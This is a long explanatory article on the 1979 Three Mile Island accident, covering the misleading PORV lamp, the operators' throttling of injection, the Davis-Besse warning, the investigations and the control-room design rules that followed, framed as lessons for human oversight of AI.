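# The Three Mile Island control room and its lessons for human oversight of AI

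## What the control room showed on 28 March 1979

The Three Mile Island accident was a loss of cooling water at Unit 2 of a nuclear power plant near Middletown, Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. It began at about four in the morning, when a set of pumps stopped. Before seven, much of the reactor core was above the water and severely damaged. The automatic safety equipment had responded correctly in the first minutes, but the operators then overrode part of it because they misread the plant's state from their displays.

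The accident changed how engineers design nuclear control rooms. Writers on artificial intelligence now cite it in arguments about human oversight, in which people monitor an automated system and have the authority and means to correct or stop it. It is an awkward example because the people in the control room wrongly overrode a machine that was responding correctly. Explaining their errors requires details about particular pipes, gauges and lamps, and short retellings tend to treat several different mistakes as one.

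### How the reactor kept its core cool

Unit 2 was a pressurized water reactor. Uranium fuel in the core heated water in a closed circuit, and four large pumps moved that water from the core to the steam generators and back. There, heat passed through the walls of thin tubes into a separate supply of water, called feedwater. The feedwater boiled, and its steam turned the turbine to make electricity. The feedwater also carried heat away from the reactor, so if it stopped flowing, the reactor's own water would heat up.

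A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down. Control rods drop into the core and stop fission almost at once, but the radioactive material left by fission keeps decaying and giving off heat. At first this heat is about 6 percent of what the reactor produces at full power, enough to ruin a core that loses its water.

The water in the closed circuit was far hotter than its ordinary boiling point, and only high pressure, normally about 2,155 pounds per square inch (psi), kept it liquid. The pressurizer, a tall tank whose base connected to the circuit, controlled this pressure. It held water in the lower part and a cushion of steam on top. Because steam compresses far more easily than water, the cushion absorbed the changes in volume as the water expanded and contracted with temperature.

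The pilot-operated relief valve, or PORV, sat on top of the pressurizer. It opens when pressure climbs too high, lets steam and water out through a drain pipe to a tank on the floor of the containment building, and should close once pressure drops. Because such a valve can stick open, the same line had a backup, the block valve, which operators could close from the control room. If the PORV stays open and nobody closes the block valve, the reactor keeps losing coolant. Engineers call this a loss-of-coolant accident, just as they would if a pipe had broken.

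For such accidents, the plant had high pressure injection, a set of emergency pumps that could force water into the circuit while it was still under pressure. The pumps started automatically when the pressure fell far enough.

The operators had no gauge for the depth of water over the core, so they inferred it from the water level in the pressurizer. That inference is reliable in normal operation. As long as liquid fills the rest of the circuit, the only free surface is in the pressurizer, so adding water anywhere raises the level there and losing water anywhere lowers it. The inference fails when steam forms somewhere else. A pocket of steam in the core pushes liquid along the pipes and up into the pressurizer, and the level there rises even though the system is losing water.

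Training had taught the operators to keep the water level in the pressurizer from getting too high. If water fills the pressurizer completely, the steam cushion is gone and the system has "gone solid". Pressure then becomes hard to control, and the swings can damage equipment.

### The room before the alarms began

The control room had panel upon panel of red, green, amber and white lights, a loudspeaker for the plant's paging system, and alarms that sounded or flashed many times an hour on a normal shift. One shift supervisor testified that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit, so the crew had to notice changes on panels that seemed to show trouble even in normal operation. Inspectors later found many instruments out of calibration. Maintenance tags, which marked equipment as out of service, hung over the panel, and one covered an indicator light that mattered that morning.

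Four men, all licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, were in charge during the early stages of the accident. William Zewe was shift supervisor for both of the plant's reactors, Fred Scheimann was foreman for Unit 2, and Edward Frederick and Craig Faust were the control room operators. When the accident started, Zewe was in a small glass-walled office behind the operators. Scheimann was elsewhere in the plant, where his crew was trying to clear a clogged pipe in the equipment that purifies the feedwater. The accident probably began when water leaked into the compressed-air lines that worked that equipment's valves.

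### The first eight minutes

The first feedwater pump stopped 36 seconds after 4:00 a.m., with the reactor at 97 percent power. Two seconds later the turbine shut down automatically. With no feedwater to carry heat away, the reactor's water warmed and expanded, squeezing the steam in the pressurizer until pressure reached 2,255 psi and the pilot-operated relief valve (PORV) opened. Pressure kept rising, and the control rods dropped eight seconds after the pump stopped. Up to this point the plant was working as designed, and the displays showed its condition fairly accurately.

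At 13 seconds, pressure had fallen to 2,205 psi and the PORV should have closed, but it stuck open. A lamp on the panel indicated that it had shut.

The lamp worked as wired. Electric power held the PORV open, and the control circuit closed the valve by cutting that power. The lamp showed only whether the power was on, and nothing connected it to the moving part of the valve. When the circuit cut the power, the lamp changed, and the operators took the change to mean that the valve had moved. Engineers call such a display a command indication. It shows the command sent to a device, and the reader has to assume that the device responded. The assumption is easy to make because it is usually correct. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Three Mile Island incident summary* lists the missing position indicator among the root causes and calls a "command to close" signal an inadequate proxy. The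 utility had installed the lamp after the PORV stuck open in an incident about a year earlier.

One second later, an operator noted that three emergency feedwater pumps had started automatically and were running. He did not notice that a valve was closed on each of the two lines from the pumps, so no water could reach the steam generators. This time the panel was accurate, and the light for each valve showed "closed". A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody has explained why the crew missed the other.

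Over the next few minutes, the pressurizer level misled the crew more than anything else. It rose for three different reasons in succession, all of which looked the same on the gauge.

At 13 seconds the operators had switched on a pump to add water, a normal step after a shutdown because water shrinks as it cools. By 48 seconds the level was rising, and the reading was accurate at that point because more water was entering the system than was leaving through the PORV. At about 1 minute 45 seconds the steam generators, cut off from their emergency supply, boiled dry. The reactor's water heated up again and expanded, which raised the level further without adding any water.

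At two minutes, pressure dropped sharply and high pressure injection started automatically, with two pumps sending in about 1,000 gallons a minute. This was the right response to a leak, but the operators did not know they had one. They saw that the water level was already high and still rising, and that large pumps were adding to it. About two and a half minutes later, Frederick shut down one pump and throttled the other until the flow was below 100 gallons a minute. He testified that the rapid rise in level "led me to believe that the high pressure injection was excessive" and that the system would soon be solid.

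Pressure was falling throughout, and the water's temperature had stopped changing after injection began. Together, these readings should have pointed to a leak. But the crew acted on the rising water level, which they had learned to take as a sign that the system had plenty of water.

About a minute after the cut, at five and a half minutes, the pressure had fallen so far that the reactor's water began to boil. Steam bubbles in the circuit pushed water from the reactor into the pressurizer, and the level rose for the third time. The operators took this as confirmation that the system held too much water, and they began to drain it through the let-down line, a pipe for removing excess coolant. The error reinforced itself. With less water going in, the pressure stayed low and the boiling continued, the bubbles kept the level high, and the high level gave the operators a reason to drain more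 water.

Eight minutes into the accident, someone realised that no feedwater was reaching the steam generators. Faust checked the valve lights, found the two closed valves and opened them. The delay did not significantly affect the outcome, but dealing with the feedwater problem took up attention while the leak continued.

### The clues that followed

The PORV stayed open for over two more hours. During that time the plant produced much evidence, some of it clear, that water was escaping.

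The clearest sign that the PORV was open was the temperature of the drain pipe below it. Steam flowing through the pipe heats it, so a hot pipe means an open valve. One of the plant's procedures gave 200°F as the sign of an open PORV. Another required operators to close the block valve once the pipe reached 130°F. Zewe remembered readings of around 230°F that morning, well above both limits, and the recorded data went as high as 285°F.

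The crew had an explanation for the high pipe temperature. The PORV or a neighbouring valve had been leaking slightly, and the pipe had stood well above 130°F for weeks without anyone closing the block valve. Zewe recalled earlier readings of about 198°F and some just over 200°F. The crew also knew that the PORV had opened for a few seconds at the start, as it should, and Zewe reasoned that the pipe would need time to cool. Each of these thoughts was reasonable on its own, but together they meant that the crew could no longer use the temperature to tell whether the valve was open, since the pipe ran hot either way. Leftover heat became a weaker explanation the longer the pipe failed to cool, however, and the crew had more than two hours to notice this.

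Other signs came from instruments and equipment around the plant:

| Time | What the operators had before them | What was happening | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:11 | An alarm for high water in the containment building's sump, its lowest collecting point | Water from the PORV had filled the drain tank and was spilling over | Did not trace it to the reactor |
| 4:20 | A neutron count above normal | Steam in the core was pushing water away from the fuel | Did not recognise the sign |
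| After 4:20 | Temperature and pressure climbing inside the containment building | Steam was escaping through the PORV and the drain tank | Turned on fans and cooling equipment |
| Soon after 5:00 | All four reactor coolant pumps shaking badly | The pumps were moving steam as well as water | Stopped two pumps at 5:14 and the last two at 5:41 |

In several of these cases the operators dealt sensibly with the symptom but did not ask what was causing it. The sump is the clearest example. Frederick took a call from the auxiliary building, next to the containment, reporting more than six feet of water in the sump, and he confirmed this on the control room computer. He did not know where the water came from and worried that it might be radioactive, so he recommended stopping the pumps that were sending it out of the containment building. They were off by 4:39. This was a careful response, but it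 left the source of the water unexplained, and the reactor was the obvious place to look.

Stopping the coolant pumps had worse consequences. The operators feared that the shaking would break the pumps or the pipes, and they had been trained to shut the pumps down. Once the last pair stopped, nothing was forcing water through the core. By about 6:00 some of the metal tubes that hold the fuel had burst, and radiation alarms in the containment building gave the first warning.

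George Kunder, the unit's superintendent of technical support, had arrived at about 4:45, expecting a routine shutdown. He found the pressurizer level so high that the gauge had reached the end of its scale, while the pressure was low. In his experience the two had always moved together. The operators said afterwards that they had never seen this combination either, in the plant or on the training simulator. They saw the contradiction but did not think of the explanation, which was that the water was boiling and the level no longer measured how much of it there was.

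At 6:22 the operators closed the block valve and the leak stopped. Accounts differ on who thought of it. Leland Rogers, the site representative of Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor, remembered asking during a telephone conference shortly after 6:00 whether the valve was shut. He recalled hearing someone go to check and come back with a yes. Frederick credited a supervisor arriving for the next shift. He also testified that the crew closed the valve because they could think of nothing else to try, which would mean they stopped the leak without having found it.

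### Three mistakes with different causes

A misleading lamp contributed to the meltdown, but blaming the lamp alone leaves out the most damaging decision of the morning. The timeline helps distinguish the effects of the lamp from those of the decision.

The lamp delayed the closing of the block valve. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the operators relied on the lamp and believed the PORV was shut, so they did not heed the other indications. If the lamp had shown the valve's actual position, someone would very probably have closed the block valve early, and a leak of a few minutes would have done little harm.

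Frederick said the injection was cut because of the rising level and the rule against going solid. He did not mention the lamp. The lamp may have contributed indirectly, since an operator who knew the valve was open might have distrusted the level. Even that is uncertain because, according to the President's Commission, the plant's emergency procedure for a stuck-open PORV did not state that the reactor would keep losing coolant until someone closed the block valve.

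The events after 6:22 are good evidence for treating the misleading lamp and the reduced water injection as separate problems. Once the block valve was shut, the lamp's false reading no longer mattered, and pressure began to rise. Yet nobody restored full injection for almost another hour, and the damage continued. By 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the 12-foot core may have been above the water, and parts of it reached 3,500 to 4,000°F or more. The operators turned the injection pumps back up at about 7:20 but kept the flow high for only 18 minutes.

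In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons left the system through the PORV and the let-down line, more than a third of the circuit's capacity. The loss averaged 320 gallons a minute. Injection at full flow supplied about 1,000 gallons a minute, roughly three times the average loss. After the operators throttled it, injection supplied less than 100 gallons a minute, at least 220 short of the average loss. These averages are only a rough guide, because the loss through the valve varied as pressure fell and steam mixed with the water, and the operators were draining part of the 32,000 gallons on purpose. But the margin is wide enough to make sense of the firmest statement the President's Commission made about cause, that without the throttling the core would have escaped damage even with the PORV stuck open.

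The operators could have saved the core either by closing the block valve early or by leaving the injection pumps alone. The second option required no diagnosis, because they only had to let the automatic system run.

More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages of the accident, and the President's Commission found that the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones or pick out those that mattered. Engineers now call this an alarm flood, when alarms arrive faster than anyone can assess them and act. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind events, and at one point it jammed and lost part of the record. Several instruments went off scale. Some indicators that could have helped were on the back of the control panel, so operators had to walk round to read them. Faust later said, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel," because it was giving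 the crew nothing useful.

The effect of the flood of alarms is harder to judge than that of the lamp or the level gauge. Frederick's testimony ties the cut in injection directly to the pressurizer level, but Faust's complaint about the alarms isn't tied to any one wrong action. Despite the alarms, the operators saw the two most important readings, a high pressurizer level and a low pressure, for most of the morning and were puzzled by them. Fewer alarms would have given them more time to think about these readings, and perhaps to connect them with the hot pipe and the water in the sump. But the operators still would not have known that the pressurizer can fill while the core runs dry when water in the reactor circuit is boiling.

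## How investigators explained the operators' decisions, 1977 to 1984

Some engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's supplier, already knew that the pressurizer could fill while the reactor was losing water, because it had happened at another of the company's plants eighteen months earlier.

### The warning from Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost feedwater. Pressure rose and the PORV opened, then stayed open because its control circuit lacked a relay. Pressure fell from 2,255 to 875 psi in about 21 minutes. *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, by Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, describes the start of the event as almost identical to the start of the Three Mile Island accident. His crew saw a high level in the pressurizer and stopped high pressure injection. The level collapsed 20 to 30 minutes later, and they had to restart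 injection. They also found the leak and shut the block valve, and the core was not damaged.

On 1 November 1977, Joseph Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, circulated a memo suggesting that the company give its customers guidance on when to stop injection. Operator training and procedures belonged to a different department, Nuclear Services. The blogger Devanney, who is openly contemptuous of the company in *A Little Background*, writes that a member of that department replied sarcastically that the Davis-Besse operators had done the right thing, since everything had come out well.

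Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling and had encouraged Kelly to write, tried again on 9 February 1978. Dunn's *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection* (1978) explained that the Davis-Besse reactor had held a mixture of steam and water, so it kept losing coolant while the gauge read high. Dunn thought it lucky that the reactor was at very low power with nearly fresh fuel. At full power, with fuel already in use for some time, he judged it "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have come out of the water.

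He proposed that operators stop high pressure injection only in one of two situations. In the first, for about ten minutes a separate low-pressure system had been steadily delivering more water than the high-pressure pumps could. In the second, pressure had returned to its normal 2,200 or 2,250 psi and the water leaving the reactor was no hotter than usual.

Neither condition held when the Three Mile Island crew cut injection, because the pressure was far below normal and falling. An operator who followed Dunn's rule would have left the pumps alone without needing a new instrument or knowing that a valve was open. But Babcock & Wilcox sent out no new instructions in the 13 months between the memo and the accident. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island called this a lack of "closure". People raised safety questions and studied them to some depth, but nobody reached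 a decision on them or told the people who most needed to know. The commission found the same pattern inside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), where staff had also warned that operators might respond wrongly to small leaks.

### Control-room studies before the accident

The industry also had a warning about its control rooms in Lockheed's 1976 *Human factors review of nuclear power plant control room design*. The Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research organisation, paid for the review. Lockheed had experience from military and space work in human factors engineering, which means designing equipment, displays, procedures and training around what people can perceive, understand and do. Over eighteen months, its team examined five working control rooms and their training simulators. They interviewed operators and trainers, watched crews at work, checked the panels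 against aerospace standards and looked into errors that plants had reported.

In four of the five control rooms, designers had put some indicators beyond the limits for viewing and some controls beyond acceptable reach, according to a later summary in *Human Factors Methods for Nuclear Control Room Design* (Seminara, Eckert and colleagues, 1979). Some layouts required one person to work a control while another read its display. The review team asked for detailed design standards. The journal *Nuclear Safety* published an account of the review in late 1977, and a follow-up article, *Survey of control-room design practices with respect to human factors engineering*, reported that designers had generally not used human factors principles in the control rooms of the day.

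These findings were mostly about reach, sightlines and layout. A utility that acted on all of them would have had a better control room, but its operators could still have believed that a full pressurizer meant the core was covered. Dunn's memo, which did not discuss control panels, had identified that belief as the danger.

### The dispute over operator error

After the accident, the plant's owner, Metropolitan Edison, showed visitors a film that blamed a mixture of equipment failures, ambiguous instruments and operator failures. Time's *Human error is to blame* called this explanation glib and offered the simpler one in its headline. The company had an obvious interest in spreading the blame, but most of the official investigations reached conclusions closer to the company's than to Time's. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), in which the audit office of the US Congress reviewed eight investigative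 reports, found that most investigators blamed a combination of equipment, training, design and procedures. It also found that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time and had treated most of them as unimportant.

The President's Commission accepted that cutting injection had turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but objected that this did not explain why trained operators had done it. The commissioners pointed to training that neglected serious accidents, procedures that operators could read as supporting the wrong action, the failure to pass on the lesson of Davis-Besse, and a control room that was adequate in normal operation but seriously deficient in an emergency. They suspected that designers had concentrated on large pipe breaks, which leave operators little time to act, and had neglected slow leaks, in which operators' actions matter a great deal.

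The investigators found the same lack of understanding at the utility, its suppliers and the NRC, which was their best evidence that the problem went beyond one crew. They concluded that, whether or not operator error explained this case, such an accident was "eventually inevitable".

Yet the commissioners wrote in the same report that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been a minor incident. They meant the phrase to include the organisations that built, ran and regulated the plant. A reader who sees it alone will probably think of the four men at the panel and reach the verdict that the rest of the report argues against.

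Derivan agreed with the inquiries about most of the institutional faults they listed, but objected that they had used "weasel words" about operator error. He had been through the same opening sequence at Davis-Besse, and he could not stop asking why the Three Mile Island crew had not known what was happening.

The NRC's Special Inquiry Group, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, reported in January 1980. It differed from the President's Commission mainly in emphasis, seeing the main safety problem as the management of nuclear plants more than their hardware. It also commissioned the most detailed study of the control room.

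### What the Essex study found

The Essex Corporation, a human factors firm, studied the first 150 minutes of the accident and described its work in *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance* (Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 1980). The team built a full-size model of the control room from 280 photographs mounted on foam board, and four of the operators who had been in the control room during the accident walked through their actions in it. The team also checked the real panels against US Army design checklists and compared the room with the control rooms of two plants of the same age, Calvert Cliffs 1 and Oconee 3.

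The displays failed 137 of 150 applicable criteria, or 91 percent, on the three parts of the main panel that covered the reactor, the pressurizer, and the feedwater and steam systems. The pressurizer displays failed 48 of 50. The control room had more than 750 alarm lights, which were not grouped by function or ranked by importance. The gauge for injection flow was about 12 feet from the valve switches, too far for the person adjusting the flow to read it.

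The comparison with the other plants matters because it tests the excuse that nobody designed control rooms any better in the late 1960s:

| | Three Mile Island 2 | Calvert Cliffs 1 | Oconee 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displays hidden from a short operator at the main console | 503 | 0 | 2 |
| Meters above that operator's eye level | 115 | 75, all with mirrored scales to prevent misreading | 1 |
| Different meanings of a red light | 14 | 6 | 4 |
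| Sampled components with labels that operators had added or changed | 43% | 65% | 34% |

Three Mile Island was clearly worse on visibility and colour, though Calvert Cliffs had needed more relabelling. The three plants' written procedures were about equally poor.

Counting broken rules can show that a control room is bad, but not that a particular fault caused a particular mistake. The study is more useful where Malone and colleagues examine the errors one at a time, because they find quite different causes.

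For the PORV, the displays were largely at fault. A US military standard already required changes in a display to reflect changes in the equipment's actual state, and the lamp did not meet it. No instrument showed flow through the drain pipe. The gauges for the tank that collected the leaking water were outside the main operating area and had no chart recorder, so an operator who walked over to them could not see whether the readings were rising or falling. The procedures gave no usable guidance on how hot the drain pipe could get after the valve had opened and closed normally.

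Operators cut injection mainly because of their training and procedures. Pressure had sometimes dropped far enough to start the pumps after an ordinary turbine shutdown, so operators had become used to bypassing the automatic system. They were also trained to reset it quickly, to keep sodium hydroxide out of the reactor. The loss-of-coolant procedure required them to bypass it and throttle the pumps however severe the accident was, and another procedure prohibited a pressurizer level above 385 inches, even in an emergency. A member of the utility's training department agreed under questioning that the loss-of-coolant procedure gave no criteria for deciding when to throttle. Dunn's rule would have contradicted several of these instructions, so the company would have had to withdraw or rewrite them as well as issue the rule.

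The displays contributed to this error because they had no gauge for the water level over the core and no warning that the water was boiling. To tell whether it was boiling, an operator had to compare temperature and pressure with curves printed in the procedures.

A third error seems to have come from the layout of the panel. The operators suspected that one of the two steam generators, B, was leaking into the containment building. They isolated it at about 87 minutes, and the pressure in the building fell slightly, which seemed to confirm their suspicion. A few minutes later an operator increased the feedwater to B, which they had just isolated, and let A boil dry. Malone and colleagues could find no logic in this. They infer that he reached for the wrong control, because the A and B controls for one pair of feedwater valves were in the opposite order to those for a related pair.

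Investigators concluded that the operators' errors were "not due to operator deficiencies" but came from the equipment, presentation of information, procedures and training. The one possible exception they allowed was that somebody had closed the emergency feedwater valves before the accident without telling the crew. Zewe, the shift supervisor, scored highest of all the plant's operators in the 1978–79 requalification examination, and the two control room operators with recorded scores were in the upper half.

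The scores make it hard to argue that this crew was unusually weak, but they are poor evidence that it could diagnose an accident. Malone and colleagues say that licensing encouraged utilities to train people to pass the examination. Only 5 percent of training time went on simulators, where operators could have practised diagnosis. Yet the training programme met 56 of the 58 standards and recommendations that the team checked, so the team reasonably concluded that the standards were the problem.

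They also asked whether different operators would have done better, and Davis-Besse offers a partial answer. The crew there, at a plant with the same supplier, made the same mistake about injection, which strongly supports blaming what operators had learned. But that crew shut the block valve within about half an hour, while the crew at Three Mile Island took more than two hours. The Davis-Besse crew had an easier problem because their reactor was at lower power, and the Three Mile Island crew also faced a misleading lamp and a drain pipe that was always hot. So the difference doesn't show that Derivan's crew were better operators, but it leaves his question open.

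Labeling an error as human or design affected how it was corrected. An NRC report on the lessons of the accident described human errors as usually open to "prompt and specific correction", while design errors might require a shutdown and a redesign. Malone and colleagues objected that many so-called human errors are design errors that lead a person to make a mistake. If a regulator classifies the use of the wrong feedwater control as human error, the operator gets more training but the panel stays the same for the next operator.

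### Perrow's argument that such accidents are normal

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought all of these explanations put too much faith in fixing the problems they identified. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will occasionally have serious accidents however well people design and run them, because they combine two properties. The first is complexity, where parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. The second is tight coupling, where one event leads quickly to the next, with little slack to stop or try something else. By "normal" he meant that such accidents follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

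Three Mile Island was Perrow's leading example. The loss of feedwater, the closed valves, the stuck PORV and the misleading lamp were each small, familiar failures, but together they produced a situation that the crew could understand only afterwards. Perrow also saw a conflict in the operators' role, because tight coupling requires drilled, immediate obedience to rules while complexity requires people on the spot to think for themselves. The crew's adherence to the rule against going solid illustrates this conflict. He argued that adding safety devices may not help, since each is another part that can fail or interact with the rest. He concluded that the United States should abandon nuclear power.

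The President's Commission was much more hopeful about equipment. Some commissioners wanted to modernise control rooms completely, but all agreed that a few fairly cheap improvements could have made the accident significantly easier to manage. The commission also used the word "inevitable" differently from Perrow, because its claim depended on a list of deficiencies that people could correct.

The two views therefore imply different results from better displays. If the commission was right, a lamp that shows the valve's real position and an indicator that warns of boiling should help operators recognise leaks sooner, and fewer small failures should turn into serious accidents. Perrow could accept that these devices would have helped on 28 March 1979 and still expect the next serious accident to come from a different combination of failures, possibly one involving the new equipment. A few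 years without a serious accident could not show which view was right, because Perrow expected such accidents to be rare anyway.

Dunn's memo poses a problem for Perrow's argument. More than a year before the accident, Dunn had understood the danger of cutting injection, which was the operators' most damaging decision, and had written a rule against it. Perrow's defenders can fairly answer that large organisations receive many warnings and that the important ones generally stand out only in hindsight. But this warning came from the manager responsible for analysing emergency cooling, described an event that had already happened, and gave the conditions under which it would damage a core.

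## How control-room design rules changed, 1979 to 2026

Within four weeks of the accident, operators had a rule much like the one Dunn had proposed the year before. The NRC's *Bulletin 79-05B* (1979), dated 21 April, required plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors to leave high pressure injection running, once it had started automatically, until they met one of two conditions. The first was that both pumps of the separate low-pressure system were each delivering more than 1,000 gallons a minute and the situation had been stable for 20 minutes. The second was that high pressure injection had run for 20 minutes and the water in all the main coolant pipes was at least 50°F below its boiling point at the current pressure, a margin engineers call subcooling. If the margin fell below 50°F after operators stopped high pressure injection, they had to restart it.

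Neither condition involved the water level in the pressurizer, the reading that had misled the Three Mile Island crew. Frederick cut injection within minutes, which would have violated the new rule's time requirement.

### Limits on the operators' discretion

The numbers in this rule, a 20-minute minimum and a 50°F margin, mattered more than the general instruction that came with them because they left much less to operators' judgement. In an earlier bulletin, the NRC had asked utilities to tell operators not to override automatic safety systems "without careful review of plant conditions". It soon replaced this with a stricter test that allowed an override only if leaving the system on would make the plant unsafe. But the crew at Three Mile Island believed that a solid system was unsafe, so they could have cut injection in good faith under either wording.

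The NRC also revised its first instructions because injecting cold water at high pressure can put dangerous stress on the steel reactor vessel. Operators now had to stop injection if it threatened the vessel, and to avoid cooling the water too far for its pressure. In October, NRC staff were still discussing with the three makers of pressurized water reactors how the proposed stopping rules differed, according to the NRC's *Summary of Meeting Held on October 12, 1979* (1979).

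At some other plants, designers had mistakenly made the automatic equipment rely on the pressurizer level. The NRC's *Bulletin 79-06A* (1979), addressed to plants with Westinghouse reactors, dealt with designs that started injection only when pressure and water level in the pressurizer were both low. The level can stay high when a PORV sticks open, so these designs might never start the pumps. The NRC told these plants to change the circuits so that low pressure alone would start injection, and to have operators start it by hand if pressure reached the set point. The automatic system at Three Mile Island correctly started injection partly because it didn't depend on the level.

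The same bulletin barred operators from basing a decision on one reading when others could confirm it. Plants had to list the signs of an open PORV, such as a hot drain pipe or rising pressure in the drain tank. They also had to direct operators to close the block valve if the PORV failed to close as pressure fell. Utilities had ten days to respond to most of these instructions, few of which required new equipment.

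### Remedies for the main failures

Changes to the control room itself took longer. The NRC published an action plan, NUREG-0660, in May 1980, and in October it collected the items approved for use in a second document, NUREG-0737. Six items correspond closely to what went wrong at Unit 2:

| Failure in 1979 | Remedy | Item |
|---|---|---|
| The PORV lamp showed the command to the valve | Indication of valve position in the control room | II.D.3 |
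| Nothing warned the crew that the water was boiling | Instruments to detect poor core cooling, including a display of the margin to boiling | II.F.2 |
| Important readings were scattered over the panels | A safety parameter display | I.D.2 |
| Procedures encouraged operators to throttle injection | New accident procedures, based on symptoms | I.C.1 |
| Layout, labels and alarms were poor | A detailed control-room design review | I.D.1 |
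| The crew missed two closed feedwater valves | A study of displays for safety systems that are out of service | I.D.3 |

Item II.D.3 covered both safety valves and relief valves, and applied to every operating plant and licence applicant, according to the NRC's *Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements*. The NRC accepted either a reliable position detector or a reliable indication of flow in the pipe below the valve, and either would have shown that the PORV was stuck open. The agency also wanted the PORV to open less often. At Unit 2 it had opened before the reactor shut down, so the NRC asked Babcock & Wilcox plants to consider new pressure settings that would shut the reactor down first, which would usually keep the pressure from reaching the PORV's opening point.

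Within three weeks of the accident, on 17 April 1979, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which gives the NRC independent technical advice, recommended that operators be shown the margin to boiling at all times. The committee noted that plants could calculate it from existing pressure and temperature instruments and ordinary steam tables. The display would replace the printed curves that operators at Unit 2 had to consult.

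This display and the limits on stopping injection depended on each other. Operators who must keep the water 50°F below boiling need to see the margin without calculating it. If the margin vanishes, they also need clear instructions to leave the pumps running, especially if years of training have taught them to do the opposite.

The safety parameter display put the most important readings in one place, so a crew could judge the state of the plant without walking along the panels. Older emergency procedures were written for particular events, such as a broken pipe, and operators had to identify the event before they could choose a procedure. The new symptom-based procedures start from readings, such as a shrinking margin to boiling, and operators restore cooling whether or not they know the cause. At Three Mile Island, such a procedure would have let the crew protect the core before anyone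 found the leak.

The remedy for the closed feedwater valves was the weakest of the six. The NRC's *Task I.D* describes only a study of whether more plants needed a system showing when safety equipment was bypassed or out of service. Such a display could help with misaligned valves, but the Unit 2 crew had missed lights that were accurate. The bulletins had already addressed the problem more directly by requiring plants to review how they checked valve positions and to notify operators whenever someone took a safety system out of service.

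By the end of 1982 the NRC had given up on a common timetable for much of this work. In *Supplement 1 to NUREG-0737* (1982), the agency replaced the earlier requirements for procedures, design reviews and safety displays with a shorter set, and asked each utility to propose its own schedule by 15 April 1983. Discussions with the industry had persuaded the NRC that general deadlines were hard to meet and left too little room to coordinate the changes. The new approach was sensible, since a new display is of little use if the procedures and training do not refer to it. It also meant that utilities were still proposing dates for some of the main improvements four years after the accident.

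### How a reviewer uses NUREG-0700

The NRC published the first edition of NUREG-0700 in 1981 to guide the design reviews. A review team compared a control room's layout, displays, controls, alarms and lighting with the guidelines, and recorded each departure as a "human engineering discrepancy". The team then ranked the discrepancies by how likely they were to cause an error and how much harm the error could do. The utility had to correct the serious ones or justify leaving them.

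Louisiana Power & Light (1982) went through this process at its Waterford 3 plant. In October the company sent the NRC a report on how it was dealing with the discrepancies found by then. It discussed the details with NRC human factors staff and their consultants in November and submitted a revised report in December.

The 1981 edition of the NRC's guidelines mainly covered panels of lamps, gauges and switches. In 1996 the NRC extended the guidelines to computer-based displays, and in 2002 it added more on computer-based procedures and on soft controls, which operators work through a screen. It published the third revision, *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*, in 2020. That revision has fourteen sections, including one on automation and one on what happens when instruments or displays partly fail.

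Each guideline contains a criterion, often with an explanation, and a code for the document it came from. One criterion is that each area of the screen should serve the same purpose from one display to the next. A reviewer may accept a design that departs from a criterion, and an appendix of general principles helps the reviewer judge how much the departure matters.

A review of the PORV lamp would begin with what the operator needed to know, which was whether the valve was open. The lamp showed only whether the valve had power. A reviewer should rank this discrepancy high, because it could hide a loss of coolant and the panel had no direct indication to contradict the lamp. A new label, such as "power to PORV", would make the display accurate, but the plant would still need a new sensor to show the operator the valve's position.

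The alarm panel had a wider set of faults. Unit 2's alarms were neither grouped nor ranked, and operators could not suppress the minor ones. Better labels or colours would have fixed little of this. The utility would have had to reconsider which conditions deserved an alarm. The current guidelines cover that choice, as well as how a system filters or suppresses alarms and how it organises and codes them.

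As a checklist, NUREG-0700 is good for finding faults in existing displays but less useful for identifying missing ones, such as the gauge for the water level over the core that Unit 2 lacked. The NRC has a separate guide, NUREG-0711, *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model*, for reviewing the whole programme of work behind a design. The 2004 edition divides that work into twelve elements, and the NRC revised the guide again in 2012.

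Several of these elements would have addressed failures that a panel inspection could miss. In task analysis, designers work out what operators must do and what information they need, which should reveal a missing gauge. The review of operating experience covers problems at earlier plants, so designers would have to consider an event like the one at Davis-Besse. In function allocation, designers decide which jobs to give to people, automatic systems or both. Near the end, plant personnel try the complete system in realistic scenarios. If they still cut injection when the pressurizer fills, the design fails the test even if every lamp meets its criterion.

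Neither guide is law. The NRC says NUREG-0711 contains "only review guidance", and legal requirements come from statutes, regulations, licences and orders. But a regulation requires applicants for new plants to use "state-of-the-art human factors principles", and NRC staff use the guides to decide whether applicants have done so. For existing control rooms, the NRC based its review on item I.D.1 of the action plan. A utility can therefore depart from a guideline, but it needs a reason that satisfies the reviewer.

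### New mismatches on digital screens

Digital control rooms removed some of the old problems. A screen can show readings side by side that were once far apart, and software can calculate the margin to boiling continuously. But operators now have to match the words and steps of a procedure to what they find on several layers of screens, and the two do not always agree.

In *Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms*, Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied 59 events reported at Chinese nuclear plants between 2021 and 2025. They classified each event as involving a departure from procedure, an interface fault, or both. Interface faults played a part in 42.6 percent of events. The odds that an event involved a departure from procedure were 2.35 times as high when there was an interface fault. The main problems were confusing meanings, where the screen did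 not match the procedure, and layouts that led operators towards the wrong action. In a simulator test, confusion over meaning accounted for 27.3 percent of the errors the team attributed to the interface.

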